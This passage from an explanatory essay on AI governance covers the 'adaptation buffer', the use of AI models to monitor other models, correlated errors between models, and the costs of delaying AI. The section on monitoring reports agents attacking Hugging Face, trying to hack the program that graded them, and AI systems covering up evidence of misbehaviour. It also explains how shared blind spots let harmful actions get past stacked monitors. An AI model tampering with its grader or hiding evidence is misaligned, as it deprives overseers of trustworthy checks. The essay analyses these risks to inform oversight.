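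In 2025, Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, suggested that societies have an "adaptation buffer" in which to prepare for a dangerous AI ability. The buffer is the time between the first advanced model with that ability, which only a few companies can afford to build, and the cheaper copies that follow. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* cites an estimate that AI training methods become about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that first cost $100 million to produce would cost about $1.2 million four years later, or less if computer chips also became cheaper.

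A buffer helps only if defenders use the time it gives them. For example, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Mythos model, which has fewer restrictions on hacking, before such abilities were common. But the buffer protects against outsiders who copy an ability. It gave Hugging Face no time to prepare, because the agents that attacked it belonged to one of the few companies at the frontier.

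### Using AI to check AI

People can't review everything thousands of agents do, so developers already use AI models to monitor other models. Such monitoring could speed up adaptation more than any new law, because a monitor can examine an action within seconds. But the monitor may fail on the same cases as the agent it checks.

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of harmful actions will get past both. But if there is an 8% that neither can detect, adding the second monitor reduces the share missed only from 10% to about 8%.

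Models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so chance would produce a match about a third of the time. The more accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. This is probably partly because developers train on much of the same text with similar methods.

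Agents can also interfere with the monitor. In the Hugging Face incident, they tried to hack into the program that graded them. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said developers should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as other critical systems.

DeBardeleben recommends that whatever proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor. A second model from another company would help somewhat, but a different kind of check would help more. The bank's two-day hold and daily limit do not depend on any model's judgement, and a clerk who reads a random sample of payments will make human mistakes rather than a model's.

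### What a delay costs

Delay can harm people too. Waymo itself estimates that six weeks without its taxis would lead to about five more crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

Whether delaying advanced AI is worthwhile depends heavily on the size of the risk. If a year's delay led to a million deaths, it would save as many lives as it lost on average by reducing the chance of a disaster that killed all 8 billion people by one in 8,000. The delay would therefore be worthwhile if the chance of such a disaster is several percent and a year of safety research would noticeably reduce it, but not if the chance is negligible. A delay might also increase the risk if it let a more careless developer take the lead.

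How much people lose by delaying also depends on what they delay. If the training of the next Claude is postponed, existing robotaxis can stay on the road and hospitals can keep using the tools they have already tested. Most of the loss is in discoveries that would come later, which nobody can count in advance. Keeping an agent at the reversible level loses much less, since the firm gives up two days per payment and some of a clerk's time.

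Some lessons come only from use. From 1960 the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey held up approval of the sedative thalidomide because she wanted better evidence of its safety, and this spared the United States most of the birth defects the drug caused elsewhere. But the decisive evidence came in 1961 from doctors in West Germany and Australia, where thousands of women had already taken it. If every country had waited, that evidence could have come only from giving the drug to a small number of patients and watching them closely.
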